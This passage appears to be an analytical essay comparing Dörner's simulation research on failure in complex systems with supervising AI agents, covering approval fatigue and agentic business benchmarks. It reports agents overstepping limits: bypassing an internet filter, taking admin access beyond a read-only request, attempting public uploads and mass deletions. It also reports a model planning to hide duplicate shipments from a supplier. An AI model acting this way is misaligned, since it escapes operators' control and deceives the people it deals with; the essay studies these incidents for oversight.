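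With 48 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A study of this size would therefore miss the connection more than half the time. If each participant governed four comparable towns and the researchers averaged the results, reliability would rise to 0.63 and the expected correlation to 0.38.

Putz-Osterloh and Gerd Lüer (1981) argued instead that intelligence helps when people can see how a system works. They had 70 students run Tailorshop, some with a diagram of the connections between the variables and some without. Intelligence test scores were significantly related to success only among those with the diagram. Putz-Osterloh and Lüer took this as a criticism of intelligence tests, because most everyday problems come without a diagram.

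Funke thought their hypothesis trivial because similar tasks naturally correlate better, and the diagram makes the simulation more like a test by sparing participants some of the searching that tests don't require. He also remarked that the diagrams used in such studies show what affects what but not when, so even the "transparent" version hid the delays. Walter Hussy's results were mixed. In one study he found a significant correlation only when the system was transparent and had few variables, but in his later moon-landing experiment, described in the previous section, mental capacity mattered either way.

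Heinz-Martin Süß and Werner Wittmann argued that researchers should combine results from several simulations before comparing them with intelligence, because a single run reflects too much luck and too many peculiarities of one system. With more reliable scores, they did find that more intelligent participants performed better.

Matthias Stadler and colleagues' 2015 meta-analysis of 47 studies found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and complex problem solving. Many of these studies used much smaller systems than Lohhausen, so the figure may not apply to a simulated town. But it makes it unlikely that intelligence and complex problem solving are unrelated in general.

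Many bright people can still fail when the correlation between intelligence and performance is 0.43. If both are normally distributed, about 64 per cent of people with above-average intelligence will also perform above average, and 36 per cent will not. The Tanaland students were well above average in intelligence, and nearly all of them ruined the region. So intelligent people are somewhat less likely to fail, but intelligence does little to prevent failure when a task is too hard for almost everyone.

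The correlation also concerns results, not errors, so we cannot tell from it whether more intelligent people jump between problems less or check their decisions more often. They might make the same mistakes and recover from them faster.

### The list of 24 errors

Many of the cases in earlier sections come from the catalogue of 24 errors that Dörner and Güss published in 2022. It draws on three simulations and a large number of people:

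| Participants | Simulation | How they worked |
|---|---|---|
| 75 German and Austrian managers on five training courses | MORO, CHOCO FINE (the chocolate firm) or both | In groups |
| 535 students from Brazil, Germany, India, the Philippines and the United States | WINFIRE | Alone |
| 114 students from Germany and the United States | MORO | Alone |

Dörner and Güss watched the participants, took notes, and sorted the errors by stages of problem solving, from noticing a problem to evaluating the outcome. They compare their approach to an ethnographer's. For each error they give one example, explain why it was an error, and suggest a motive. They say they did not measure how often errors occurred or which groups made them most.

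The total of 724 people makes the catalogue look better supported than it is. The 535 students who fought simulated forest fires supply only four of the 24 examples. Fifteen come mainly from CHOCO FINE, which only the managers played. The other five come from MORO. They all describe teams, and the students worked alone, so these players must also have been managers. Most of the catalogue therefore rests on no more than a few dozen management teams. Dörner and Güss didn't record the managers' ages or sex.

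For some errors, especially collecting too much information, Dörner and Güss indicate roughly how common they were with phrases such as "many groups". But they don't report whether an independent observer would have identified the same errors.

Even an observer in the room sometimes finds it hard to decide what counts as an error. One student let the mayor's house burn because, he said, the mayor did nothing for the people. Dörner and Güss count this as an error because the fire destroyed the whole city and spread to the forest. If the wind had turned, they might have recorded only an odd opinion. They watched decisions as people made them to avoid judging by the outcome, but they knew the outcomes when they wrote.

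The motives are the weakest part of the catalogue, because Dörner and Güss assigned them afterwards. They propose ways to strengthen the evidence for the catalogue, such as extracting errors from the program's log files, coding videos and counting the errors.

In the study's defence, researchers have to describe failure patterns before they can count them, and its examples are specific enough for others to look for. Dörner and Güss also warn trainers against handing out the list as a set of rules, because the same behaviour can be a mistake in one situation and sensible in another.

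### A whole town or a few variables

The criticisms of Lohhausen led many researchers to build much smaller systems. In one by Funke, participants used poison, fertiliser and pest-eating insects to influence the numbers of beetles and leaves and the water pollution. They explored the system for four rounds and had to reach a set target in the fifth. Because Funke could change one feature at a time, he showed that more connections between the variables and longer delays each made a considerable difference to what people learned and how well they controlled the system. The connections mattered more than the delays. Researchers could not have shown this with Lohhausen, because everything in it varies at once.

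Experiments with small systems also showed that Dörner and Reither's explanation of the famines in Tanaland, "linear thinking", was too sweeping. Thalmaier's participants, 20 mathematics students, learned to handle the nonlinear course of the simulated moon landing within 20 attempts. In a simulation of a farming state called Summaria, some psychology students mastered exponential change, and many formed suitable hypotheses. However, Preussler (1985) concluded from a predator-prey model that people can't forecast exponential growth. People do have difficulty with growth, but it depends on the task and on practice.

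Buchner, too, has worked with small systems that researchers can describe completely. These systems are appealing because a researcher who knows every rule can compare what the participant believes with what is true and tell a bad decision from bad luck.

Dörner replied in the 1980s that isolating a few variables reveals little about how people normally think, because in ordinary life those variables interact with many others. He argued that psychologists should first describe behaviour carefully, as naturalists collect beetles and butterflies. Some support comes from Hesse (1982), who gave 120 students the same system in two forms, one about nomads and cattle and one with Latin letters in place of the names. Good and poor problem-solvers worked differently depending on the form, so a researcher who removes the story may also change the behaviour.

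In 2017 Dörner and Funke, two old opponents, argued jointly in *Complex Problem Solving: What It Is and What It Is Not* that concern with reliable measurement had led researchers to pay less attention to the content of the problems. A task with a handful of variables and a fixed target is easy to score, but it leaves out much of what made Lohhausen hard, such as working out what one wants and choosing between conflicting goals.

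Both sides have a point, and whether a rich or a simple simulation is more useful depends on the error. Researchers need something like a simulated town to observe thematic vagabonding, because people can't jump between problems in a cold store with one dial. But they need a system as simple as the cold store to find out whether delay causes overcorrection. A useful compromise would be to observe an error in a rich simulation first, then build the smallest system in which it still occurs.

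### A grade for each pattern

"Measured" below means researchers counted or calculated something. "Repeatedly observed" means they described the pattern in several people or teams but gave no count. "Anecdote" means the evidence is one or two cases or a general description.

| Pattern | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Thematic vagabonding | Measured | Poor mayors' decisions correlated less from sitting to sitting, and Reither (1981) found more jumps between topics among new aid workers than among experienced ones |
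| Overcorrection | Measured for delays, anecdote for showing strength | The students in the drinking simulation overshot further when the delay was longer, but the plan to drop milk chocolate is a single case |
| Neglect of side effects | Repeatedly observed | Nearly all Tanaland runs and several MORO teams |
| Encapsulation | Repeatedly observed | Many Tanaland participants narrowed their work to a few areas over time, and there are single cases such as the telephone boxes |
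| Methodism | Repeatedly observed | Several chocolate teams relied on a fixed profit calculation, and one repeated a sales plan that had worked before |
| Ballistic action | Anecdote | The MORO team that never examined its nutrition campaign |
| Reductive hypothesis | Anecdote | Schaub's political example and the team that raised the price of bitter chocolate |
| Repair-service behaviour | Anecdote | Dörner's and Schaub's general descriptions |

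The grades concern whether people behave in these ways, not whether the behaviour causes failure. Only the effect of delay on overcorrection is supported by a controlled experiment, which was done outside Dörner's big simulations.

A pattern with a low grade can still be common. Ballistic action, for example, may be very common, and it would be easy to count in MORO, where participants have to ask for every figure. If a team takes 30 measures and later asks about the results of 12, it has left 60 per cent unchecked. A researcher could calculate the same share from the log of someone who supervises AI agents, if the log records which results that person opened.

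## Whether experience and training protect people from these errors

Managers seem to have supplied 20 of the 24 examples in the catalogue of errors by Dörner and Güss, so experienced people also make the errors Dörner described. This matters for AI operations because the people who run or audit them are mostly professionals, while the students who ruined Tanaland had probably never governed anything. To find out whether professionals make these errors less often than beginners, researchers have to give both groups the same task.

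### Aid workers and business owners

In 1981, Franz Reither, who had worked on both Tanaland and Lohhausen, compared experienced development-aid workers with new ones. The new ones jumped between topics more, so experience seems to reduce thematic vagabonding. However, people can stay with a topic because they understand it or because they apply the same programme in every village. In the second case, they have replaced vagabonding with methodism, and researchers could not detect this by counting jumps.

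People also learn less from years in a job when the results arrive late. An aid worker who drills wells during a three-year posting may go home before the groundwater runs low, and remember the wells as a success.

Business experience helped somewhat in CHOCO FINE, the simulated chocolate firm. *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* (Donovan, Güss and Naslund, 2015) reports preliminary studies with 150 people in the United States, in which business owners finished with the most money, followed by business students and then psychology students. But the firm's profit declined in all three groups. The owners may also have differed from the students in more than experience, since people who are bad at business tend not to stay business owners.

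### Twenty groups of specialists

*Trappings of Expertise and the Pursuit of Failure* (Ramanarayan, 1993) describes a study in which 20 groups of three people with business training managed MANUTEX, a simulated garment factory, for 24 simulated months. Each group had three hours, or seven and a half minutes per simulated month.

The specialists produced a lot of analysis but hesitated to apply standards, make choices and commit to a position, so they tended to postpone or avoid action. The MORO groups that spent half their time preparing behaved similarly. Business training may even encourage this delay, because someone who knows how to calculate ten financial ratios can work through all ten before deciding anything.

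Each group also developed a routine for collecting data. Ramanarayan compares the routine to a control panel, which directs the group's attention to some areas and away from others. For example, a group that checks sales, stock and cash every month will notice a fall in sales at once, but it won't learn that machines are wearing out until production drops. The routine saves time, which a group with seven minutes per month needs, but nobody in the group has a reason to ask what the routine leaves out.

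When things did not go as planned, the groups strongly tended to shrink the firm and mainly tried to make as few mistakes as possible. That sounds like a step towards encapsulation, although a firm that is losing money sometimes does have to shrink.

Ramanarayan later published an article on such simulations with Stefan Strohschneider and Harald Schaub. Donovan and colleagues cite it for the finding that poor performance was associated with errors such as failing to check the effects of decisions, and not with a lack of managerial knowledge. On that account, people with a business education would still be prone to ballistic action.

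The study can't show that any of these errors was worse among specialists, because no untrained groups ran the same factory. Students might have postponed decisions just as long, or acted sooner and ruined the firm faster.

### The cherry tree and the machine

An experiment by Beckmann, which Buchner reviews, illustrates more clearly how existing knowledge can do harm. Some participants controlled an abstract machine with three dials and three gauges. Others looked after a simulated cherry tree, adjusting its water, light and warmth and watching the number of cherries, leaves and insects. Both systems ran on the same equations.

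Participants learned a good deal about the machine but nothing about the tree. Buchner attributes this to the ideas people already had about trees, which were wrong for this one but which they kept. They had no such ideas about the machine, so they had to find out what each dial did.

None of these people were experts on cherry trees, and a fruit grower might have noticed sooner that this one behaved oddly. But the result suggests that experience helps when a new system works like the old one, and may put people at a disadvantage without their realising it when the new system only looks similar. A manager who has led programmers for twenty years could be in either position when a team of AI agents takes over the programming.

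### Students in India and Germany

In *The Fate of the Moros*, Strohschneider and Güss (1999) had university students from India and Germany govern the herders in one of two versions of the MORO simulation. The German students took a more active, control-oriented approach and made fewer strategic and tactical errors. In another account of the experiment, Strohschneider adds that the Indian students relied more on feedback and asked for more information about the context, and that the groups differed in both versions. If Dörner's patterns were the unavoidable result of how little people can keep in mind, we would expect much the same strategies everywhere.

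Strohschneider and Güss attribute such differences to what people have learned in their culture and to the constraints they have to act under. A strategy that looks timid in a game may be sensible for someone who grew up where bold plans often fail for reasons outside the planner's control.

The number of errors also depends on what the researchers counted as an error. Strohschneider had helped create MORO in Germany, and an observer who expects a development worker to take control may be quicker to see waiting as a mistake. The difference in strategy is therefore more convincing than the ranking.

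Güss and Dörner (2011) found a similar contrast in *Cultural differences in dynamic decision-making strategies in a non-linear, time-delayed task*, which used a task with delayed effects, like the cold store. People who adapted their decisions to the system did best, and those who swung between extremes did worst. German and US participants adapted more often, while Indian, Filipino and Brazilian participants swung between extremes more often. The differences remained after Güss and Dörner controlled for age, gender, computer experience and intelligence.

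Neither study isolates culture as the cause, because students in different countries also differ in their schooling and in how familiar they are with such games. But if these habits are learned, a course might change them.

### Three questions during a fire

At the end of his 1983 lecture, Dörner did not know whether his theory could lead to a training method. Teaching people to reflect on their own thinking was an obvious place to start, because the successful participants had done so more often. People seldom do this without a prompt. Donovan and colleagues mention an earlier analysis of recordings from two simulations, in which participants who thought aloud said little about their own approach.

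Güss, Evans and colleagues (2009) tested such a prompt in *Conscious versus Unconscious Processing in Dynamic Decision Making Tasks*. In a fire-fighting simulation, some participants had to answer three questions: what they understood well about the game, what they did not, and what they would do differently when they returned to it. They then performed better than participants who received no such help and participants who did an unrelated task during a break.

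The unrelated task helps rule out the possibility that the questions worked only by giving people a rest. It also let the researchers test a rival idea. Earlier research had suggested that people choose better among many alternatives if they stop thinking about them consciously for a while, because unconscious thought has more capacity. Conscious thought did better in this experiment, but Güss and colleagues report the benefit only for the more complex of their two tasks.

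The second question is probably the most valuable one for Dörner's patterns. A team that has to name what it does not understand may notice that it does not know how the herd grows or how the flies breed. The team could also give a reassuring answer, and people protecting their feeling of competence have a motive to do so.

### Ten minutes of slides

Donovan and colleagues tested a short course on 69 business students in the United States, about 80 per cent of whom had held jobs above entry level. An experimenter spent ten minutes showing 38 of them eight slides on the steps of a decision, from setting goals to checking effects. They also got a handout with three questions about what they had done well, what they could do better, and how they could use the steps more effectively. The other 31 had no training. All 69 students then ran CHOCO FINE for at least eight simulated months, and the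 trained students kept the handout beside them.

Technical problems spoiled the data of four students, which left 36 trained and 29 untrained. The firm started with about $2.18 million.

| Average result | Trained | Untrained | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance over the eight months | $1.66 million | $1.22 million | Yes |
| Changes to advertising, sales representatives and spending on information | 16.1 | 10.6 | Yes |
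| Orders for nut chocolate that the firm did not fill | 113 | 146 | Yes |
| Orders for bitter chocolate that the firm did not fill | 38 | 58 | No |
| Sales representatives | 16 | 23 | Yes |
| Production | 509 | 554 | Yes |
| Sales | 311 | 322 | No |
| Changes made after a bad second month | 1.8 | 1.5 | No |

The difference in the balance is large, nearly one standard deviation, but trained students sold no more chocolate than the others. They produced less and employed fewer representatives, so they seem to have lost less money mainly by spending less. That is reasonable for a struggling firm, but it is a narrower achievement than understanding the market.

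The last row of the table is the most relevant to Dörner's patterns. By the end of the second month, 52 of the 65 firms had less than $2 million. The course had told students to check the effects of their decisions. Donovan and colleagues expected the trained students running these 52 firms to change their failing strategy more than the untrained students did, but found no significant difference.

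The trained students changed their settings more often overall, and people who made more changes to advertising tended to have more money. However, frequent changes are not good in themselves. People in the cold store overcorrect by making them, and a chocolate firm needs time to see what an advertisement has done.

The researchers did not assign students to the two groups at random. Each group was one section of the same evening course, taught by the same professor. The sections were similar in age, gender and computer experience, but they could have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how many students worked in retail. The trained section also got ten minutes of an experimenter's attention that the other did not, so some of its students may simply have tried harder.

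It is also unclear whether reflection caused the course's effect. After the game, all the students filled in a questionnaire about how much they reflect on their thoughts and feelings. The trained students scored 4.51 out of 7 and the untrained students 4.55. The course may have made people reflect on the firm without changing how they described themselves in general, but nobody observed them reflecting.

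More reflective students lost money more slowly, but the connection was weak. Questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.23 with average balance, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the differences between students. Donovan and colleagues also conclude that the least reflective students gained most from the training, but their test found no significant difference between the gains of more and less reflective students, so a company could not use this result to decide whom to train.

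### A handout of sixteen errors

*Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training* (2024) is a better test because Hermida and Güss randomly assigned the participants in their CHOCO FINE experiment. Before the game, one group received a list of 16 common errors, arranged by the steps of a decision. One of these errors was focusing on the present and neglecting how a situation will develop. Hermida and Güss analysed 76 people in CHOCO FINE and another 99 in WINFIRE, the forest-fire simulation.

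People with the list of general advice performed better in both CHOCO FINE and the fire simulation. The two tasks have little in common, since CHOCO FINE moves to the next month only when the participant is ready, while the fires keep spreading as the participant hesitates. So the same general advice can help with different kinds of problem. In both simulations, people who tended to leave things as they were did worse.

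This is more encouraging than Dörner and Güss would suggest, since they had warned trainers against handing out their catalogue as a set of rules. Perhaps a list still works as a reminder.

Before the analysis, Hermida and Güss removed five extreme results from CHOCO FINE, all from firms with total capital below minus $1.79 million in month 12. Three of the 45 people with the list ran such firms, as did two of the 38 without it. Removing outliers is a common way to stop a few results from dominating an average, but here it excluded the kind of disaster Dörner wanted to explain. Five cases are far too few to settle anything, but they give no sign that the list prevented such disasters.

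People's reports of their own errors did not always match their performance. Those with the list performed better than the others in both CHOCO FINE and WINFIRE, but they reported fewer errors only in CHOCO FINE. A list of errors may help people avoid some and notice others they would have overlooked, and the two effects could cancel out in a questionnaire. Anyone who evaluates a course by asking participants how many mistakes they made could therefore miss a real benefit or see one that isn't there.

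### What carries over to another task

People who play the same simulation twice usually do better the second time, but they may have learned only facts specific to that simulation, such as that nut chocolate runs out in the first half of the month. Those facts would not help them manage herds in the Sahel. Doing better on a new simulation is stronger evidence that people have learned to deal with complex systems in general.

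The courses by Donovan and colleagues and by Hermida and Güss are somewhere in between. They taught general advice without practice in the game, so the game was new to the participants. But participants used the advice straight away, and neither experiment tested anyone on a second simulation or again some weeks later, so the higher scores may be due more to having just heard the advice than to a lasting skill.

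In a stricter test, which Hermida and Güss summarise, Kretzschmar and Süss (2015) trained some of 110 students for up to seven hours on five different simulations, then had all 110 work on a sixth. The trained students were better at finding out how it worked but no better at controlling it. If the two groups were equally large, the study would have missed a real benefit of about 0.37 standard deviations roughly half the time, so the training may have improved control a little, but it clearly did not improve it greatly.

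Hermida and Güss suggest that the training failed to improve control because it included no feedback and no instruction about reflection or errors. This is possible, and their result with the list of errors fits this explanation. Knowing how a system works and controlling it may also be separate abilities. Buchner describes an experiment by Donald Broadbent (1977) with the opposite result. Participants managed a city's transport by changing the parking fees and the time between buses. They controlled the system satisfactorily but could not answer questions about it.

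A course for operators of AI systems could easily improve their ability to explain a system without improving their ability to control it. An operator may explain delays and side effects perfectly in an exam and still not check the results of last week's change. Auditors seldom have to control a system, so the ability to explain one is more useful to them. But they must also decide when to stop gathering information and reach a finding, which the MANUTEX groups found hard.

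None of these experiments trained people to supervise AI agents, so any benefit for that work is inferred from simulations of chocolate production and forest fires. A direct test would train operators on one simulated fleet of agents, then test them a month later on a different kind of work, without a handout. It should measure behavior, such as how many of their decisions they check and how soon they change a failing plan. Companies can reasonably try a short list of errors and a few questions at fixed times, since these take little effort. Until someone runs such a test, though, the fact that staff have taken the course does not justify dropping a safeguard.

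## How supervising AI operations resembles and differs from governing the simulated town

The courses in the last section prepared people to manage a chocolate firm or a forest fire. How much such a course would help someone in charge of AI agents depends on how similar the jobs are. The table compares a mayor of Lohhausen with an operator and an auditor of an AI operation. The first six rows cover the six features that Schaub says make a task complex, and the other five cover conditions of the work that he does not list.

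| | Lohhausen mayor | Operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much matters at once | More than 2,000 variables in one town | Several agents and everything they can change | More records than anyone can read |
| Connections | The program fixes them | Agents can find new ones | The same, traced backwards |
| Change without intervention | The program works out each new month | Agents keep working | The records stay as they are, but the operation moves on |
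| Hidden parts | Questions get true answers | Logs and agents' reports may be wrong | The operator decides what to keep and hand over |
| Goals | Vague, so the mayor must define them | Often a precise target that leaves things out | A client or a law sets the assignment |
| Novelty | High at first, then falling | Returns with each new model | Returns with each client |
| Does time stop for thinking? | Yes, within the sitting | Only if the operator pauses the work | Mostly, until the deadline |
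| Can one undo an action? | No | Often, but rarely outside the company's own systems | One can correct a report, perhaps after people have relied on it |
| What the log holds | Questions, decisions and thinking aloud | Agents' actions and the operator's approvals, seldom reasons | Findings, seldom the questions dropped |
| Means of acting | Orders that the program carries out as given | Agents that choose their own steps | Findings that others must act on |
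| Who bears a failure | Simulated citizens, and the participant's pride | The company, its customers and outsiders | People who relied on the report |

The mayor's column describes the simulation Dörner's group built, while the other two describe typical jobs. The next table lists the inferred effect of each difference on the failure patterns.

| Difference from Lohhausen | Likely effect | Why |
|---|---|---|
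| More to watch or read | More vagabonding by operators, more encapsulation by auditors | Operators get called away, and auditors have to pick a part they can finish |
| Connections can change | More neglect of side effects | Nobody can list the routes in advance |
| Agents keep working | More repair-service behaviour | A newer alarm keeps arriving |
| Answers may be false | More untested and reductive hypotheses | A plausible report saves the work of looking |
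| Precise targets | Less vagabonding, more neglect of side effects | People know when they have finished, but look only at the target |
| Frequent new models | More methodism | A precaution may suit only the old model |
| Operators can pause | Less overcorrection | The last change has time to show its effect |
| Many actions are reversible | Less harm from overcorrection, more ballistic action | Checking seems less urgent |
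| Detailed logs | Less ballistic action | People can still check weeks later |
| Agents choose their own steps | More neglect of side effects | The order does not show how the agent will carry it out |
| Real people bear the failure | Uncertain for every pattern | High stakes make people careful, but a threat to their competence may not |

Researchers have evidence on some of these rows and hardly any on others.

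### Thinking while the agents work

Lohhausen stood still while its mayor thought, whereas AI agents keep working while their operator reads. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses millions of interactions, the typical turn of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. With turns this short, supervising the agent is more like having a conversation than governing a town.

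The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January. Anthropic has since changed the default so that the agent asks for permission less often. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions.

People do not read any faster, though. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. If a job takes eight hours to write and two to review, agents that write ten times as fast cut the total to 2.8 hours, and review's share rises from 20 to 71 per cent. The reviewer works at the same pace but now holds everyone up, and will feel some pressure to behave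 like the reviewers whom He and colleagues studied, who approved more and commented less.

An operator can pause AI work to regain the quiet that the simulated town's mayor had. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

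Operators can therefore pause, but they lose weeks of work while their competitors carry on, so they are tempted to wait for proof of damage. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and in June its on-call staff had seen no need to stop the tests that later led to the break-in. A mayor in Lohhausen could think for ten minutes without harming the town, so the simulation doesn't show how people behave when stopping to think sets them back this much.

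### Clicking "approve"

Much of an operator's work can be approving an AI's requests. Claude Code, for example, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they were told it was for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused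 it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

These people saw the decision and could have stopped it, a chance the MORO team no longer had after its nutrition campaign. But the constant requests seem to have led them to click approve out of habit. Dörner's participants had to come up with each measure themselves, so nobody in Lohhausen could start approving measures without reading them.

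The testers were not working on their own code, and they may be more careful when they are. Anthropic also published the result while promoting the alternative, "auto mode", in which a second AI system (a classifier) checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that constantly asking people to confirm actions does not make them safe. But he wants independent verification that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

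Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents for approval. A plan is more like a mayor's decision than a single command is, because it states a purpose and leaves room for another way of achieving it. A single command may mean little to the person reading it. Users may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so the 39 per cent does not measure how well they recognise danger. It does suggest that operators do better to review a few plans than many single commands.

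### What experienced users do

The February study found that as people gain experience, they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for those with 750 sessions. New users interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9 per cent.

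Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, experienced users are avoiding ballistic action, which means making a decision without then checking its results, and operators may learn to avoid it on the job.

But these rates are per turn, and turns can differ in length. Suppose a newcomer's turns last two minutes on average and an experienced user's last four. In 100 turns, the newcomer interrupts 5 times in 200 minutes, or 1.5 times an hour. The experienced user interrupts 9 times in 400 minutes, or 1.35 times an hour, which if anything suggests slightly less close watching. People who dislike the tool will also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

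Only some interruptions are corrections. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. In another 7 per cent, they already had what they needed. If these shares also hold for experienced users, those users correct or inform Claude in about 3 turns out of 100. Claude classified the reasons, so these figures depend on the judgment of the system being supervised.

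An interruption shows that someone was watching during the work, but not that anyone looked at the result a month later, the check that would have mattered for the wells in the Sahel.

### Steps that nobody ordered

When a mayor of Lohhausen ordered houses, the program built them, but an AI agent decides how to carry out an order and may try another way if the first fails. Anthropic gives three examples from inside the company, all of which auto mode blocked. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a role with full administrative control. In the third, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors.

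At least the first two orders look as harmless as drilling a well. Someone who thought hard about the consequences of uploading a report to the internal drive would consider who might read it there, but not what happens if the drive is unavailable. An operator has to foresee both the effects of an order and how an agent might carry it out, so side effects should be easier to overlook than they were in Lohhausen.

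Unlike the simulated town, AI agents can also ask what the operator wants. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 13 per cent it asked about a vague or incomplete request. A mayor who had to say whether "prosperity" meant jobs or money in the bank would have discovered the conflict between them sooner. But Anthropic warns that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Someone supervising five agents must also switch between windows to answer their questions.

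People are less involved where agents have the most freedom. Anthropic also examined single actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. One reason is that nobody can approve every step of a job that has thousands. Some of these companies may also check the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

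Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Agents taking 10,000 actions a day would take about 80 irreversible ones if they matched that average. The low share is reassuring about the typical action, but an operator who sees about 124 reversible actions for every irreversible one can learn to expect that nothing bad will happen.

### The person who clicked

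An auditor who arrives after an incident has to work backwards from a known outcome. Dörner and Güss call this "outcome sampling" and used simulations to avoid it.

Suppose an auditor examines 50 harmful actions by AI agents and finds that the operator approved 45 of them without opening the details. To learn whether harm was more common when operators skipped the details, the auditor must also look at harmless actions. If operators skipped the details of 90 per cent of those too, harmful actions were no more common among the requests they skipped than among those they opened. An AI operation usually logs harmless actions as well, as a microworld does, so auditors can follow Dörner's method if their assignment gives them time.

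Auditors who look only at disasters may settle on the reductive hypothesis that the operator was careless. Schaub notes that errors usually become visible where somebody acts. People blamed the operators at Chernobyl and the captain of the capsized ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, although in many such cases faults in design or management had already put the operators in a dangerous position. In an AI operation, the log shows who approved the command. It takes more work to notice that the same person had already answered 60 requests that afternoon, and that somebody had designed the software to require approval so often.

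### Who pays for a failure

Ruining the simulated town of Lohhausen might upset participants, but it cost them no money. Failure at Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna, would cost money, and the founders and employees would bear the consequences rather than Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the start-up Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a credit card and the job of running the shop, including managing its two human employees. The founders also signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in total.

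These operators are unusual, however, because they want to find out where the agent fails. One of them, Lukas Petersson, said it was fine if parts did not work, since that shows how far away full automation is. According to Dörner's theory, they should find it easy to look at bad results, because the agent's failures do not make them feel incompetent. A manager who has promised the board that agents will halve costs should find it harder, because every bad result counts against his own judgement.

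Some evidence from real work suggests that high stakes do not make up for approval fatigue. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode, 2.4 per cent did. But a model graded the harm, the sample contained only flagged sessions, and users may have chosen manual approval for their riskier work.

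### A language model in the mayor's seat

An operator who puts an agent in charge of a business gives it a job like the mayor's, and would want to know whether it makes the mayor's mistakes. Several groups now have language models run simulated firms for months or years of simulated time. *Business Arena* (2026), which introduces one such simulation, lists the difficulties of the task as hidden conditions, a changing market and decisions that affect each other. That list could also describe Lohhausen. The paper also describes the problem that divided Dörner and his critics, which is that realistic markets are hard to score and simple ones leave out what makes business difficult.

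The best-known test is Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. A model gets $500 and a vending machine and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, orders goods and stocks the machine. Some suppliers try to cheat, deliveries arrive late, and reliable firms go out of business. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

GPT-6 Astra has the highest average balance after a year, $15,515, in Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which gives results as of 24 September. The table compares the three models it adds with their predecessors:

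| Company | Models | Predecessor's average | New model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Sol | $9,619 | $14,428 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, then Grok 4.7 | $9,047 | $10,537 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, then Opus 5.5 | $11,182 | $9,235 |

So the best models run this small business successfully. Some have also improved quickly, since the earlier Grok 4.3 ended its year with only $35. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, which is four times Astra's result. This figure is what a good player could achieve, not an average of actual human results.

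Some simulations are less forgiving. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), models run a start-up for 500 simulated days, and most leading models struggle to finish without going bankrupt.

### Similar mistakes with other causes

Some of the models' errors resemble ones Dörner described. GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before it had an order specification, and the supplier turned out to be out of business. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs as blaming the error on too much trust in the environment and the suppliers. Like the chocolate team that blamed its dealers, the model acted on an assumption it could have checked.

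Other errors resemble Dörner's patterns but probably have different causes. In *YC-Bench* (2026), a model runs a start-up for a year but can see only its last 20 turns, so it has to keep notes. If it does not write down which clients are out to exploit it, it makes the same costly mistake with them again. The model has lost the whole episode, so its error differs from the methodism it could be mistaken for, in which a chocolate team remembers its success but forgets the conditions. Telling the model to take better notes might therefore solve the problem, though the same advice would not help the team much.

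Notes can also preserve bad habits. In Vending-Bench, Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and wrote a policy in its notes to hide them from the supplier.

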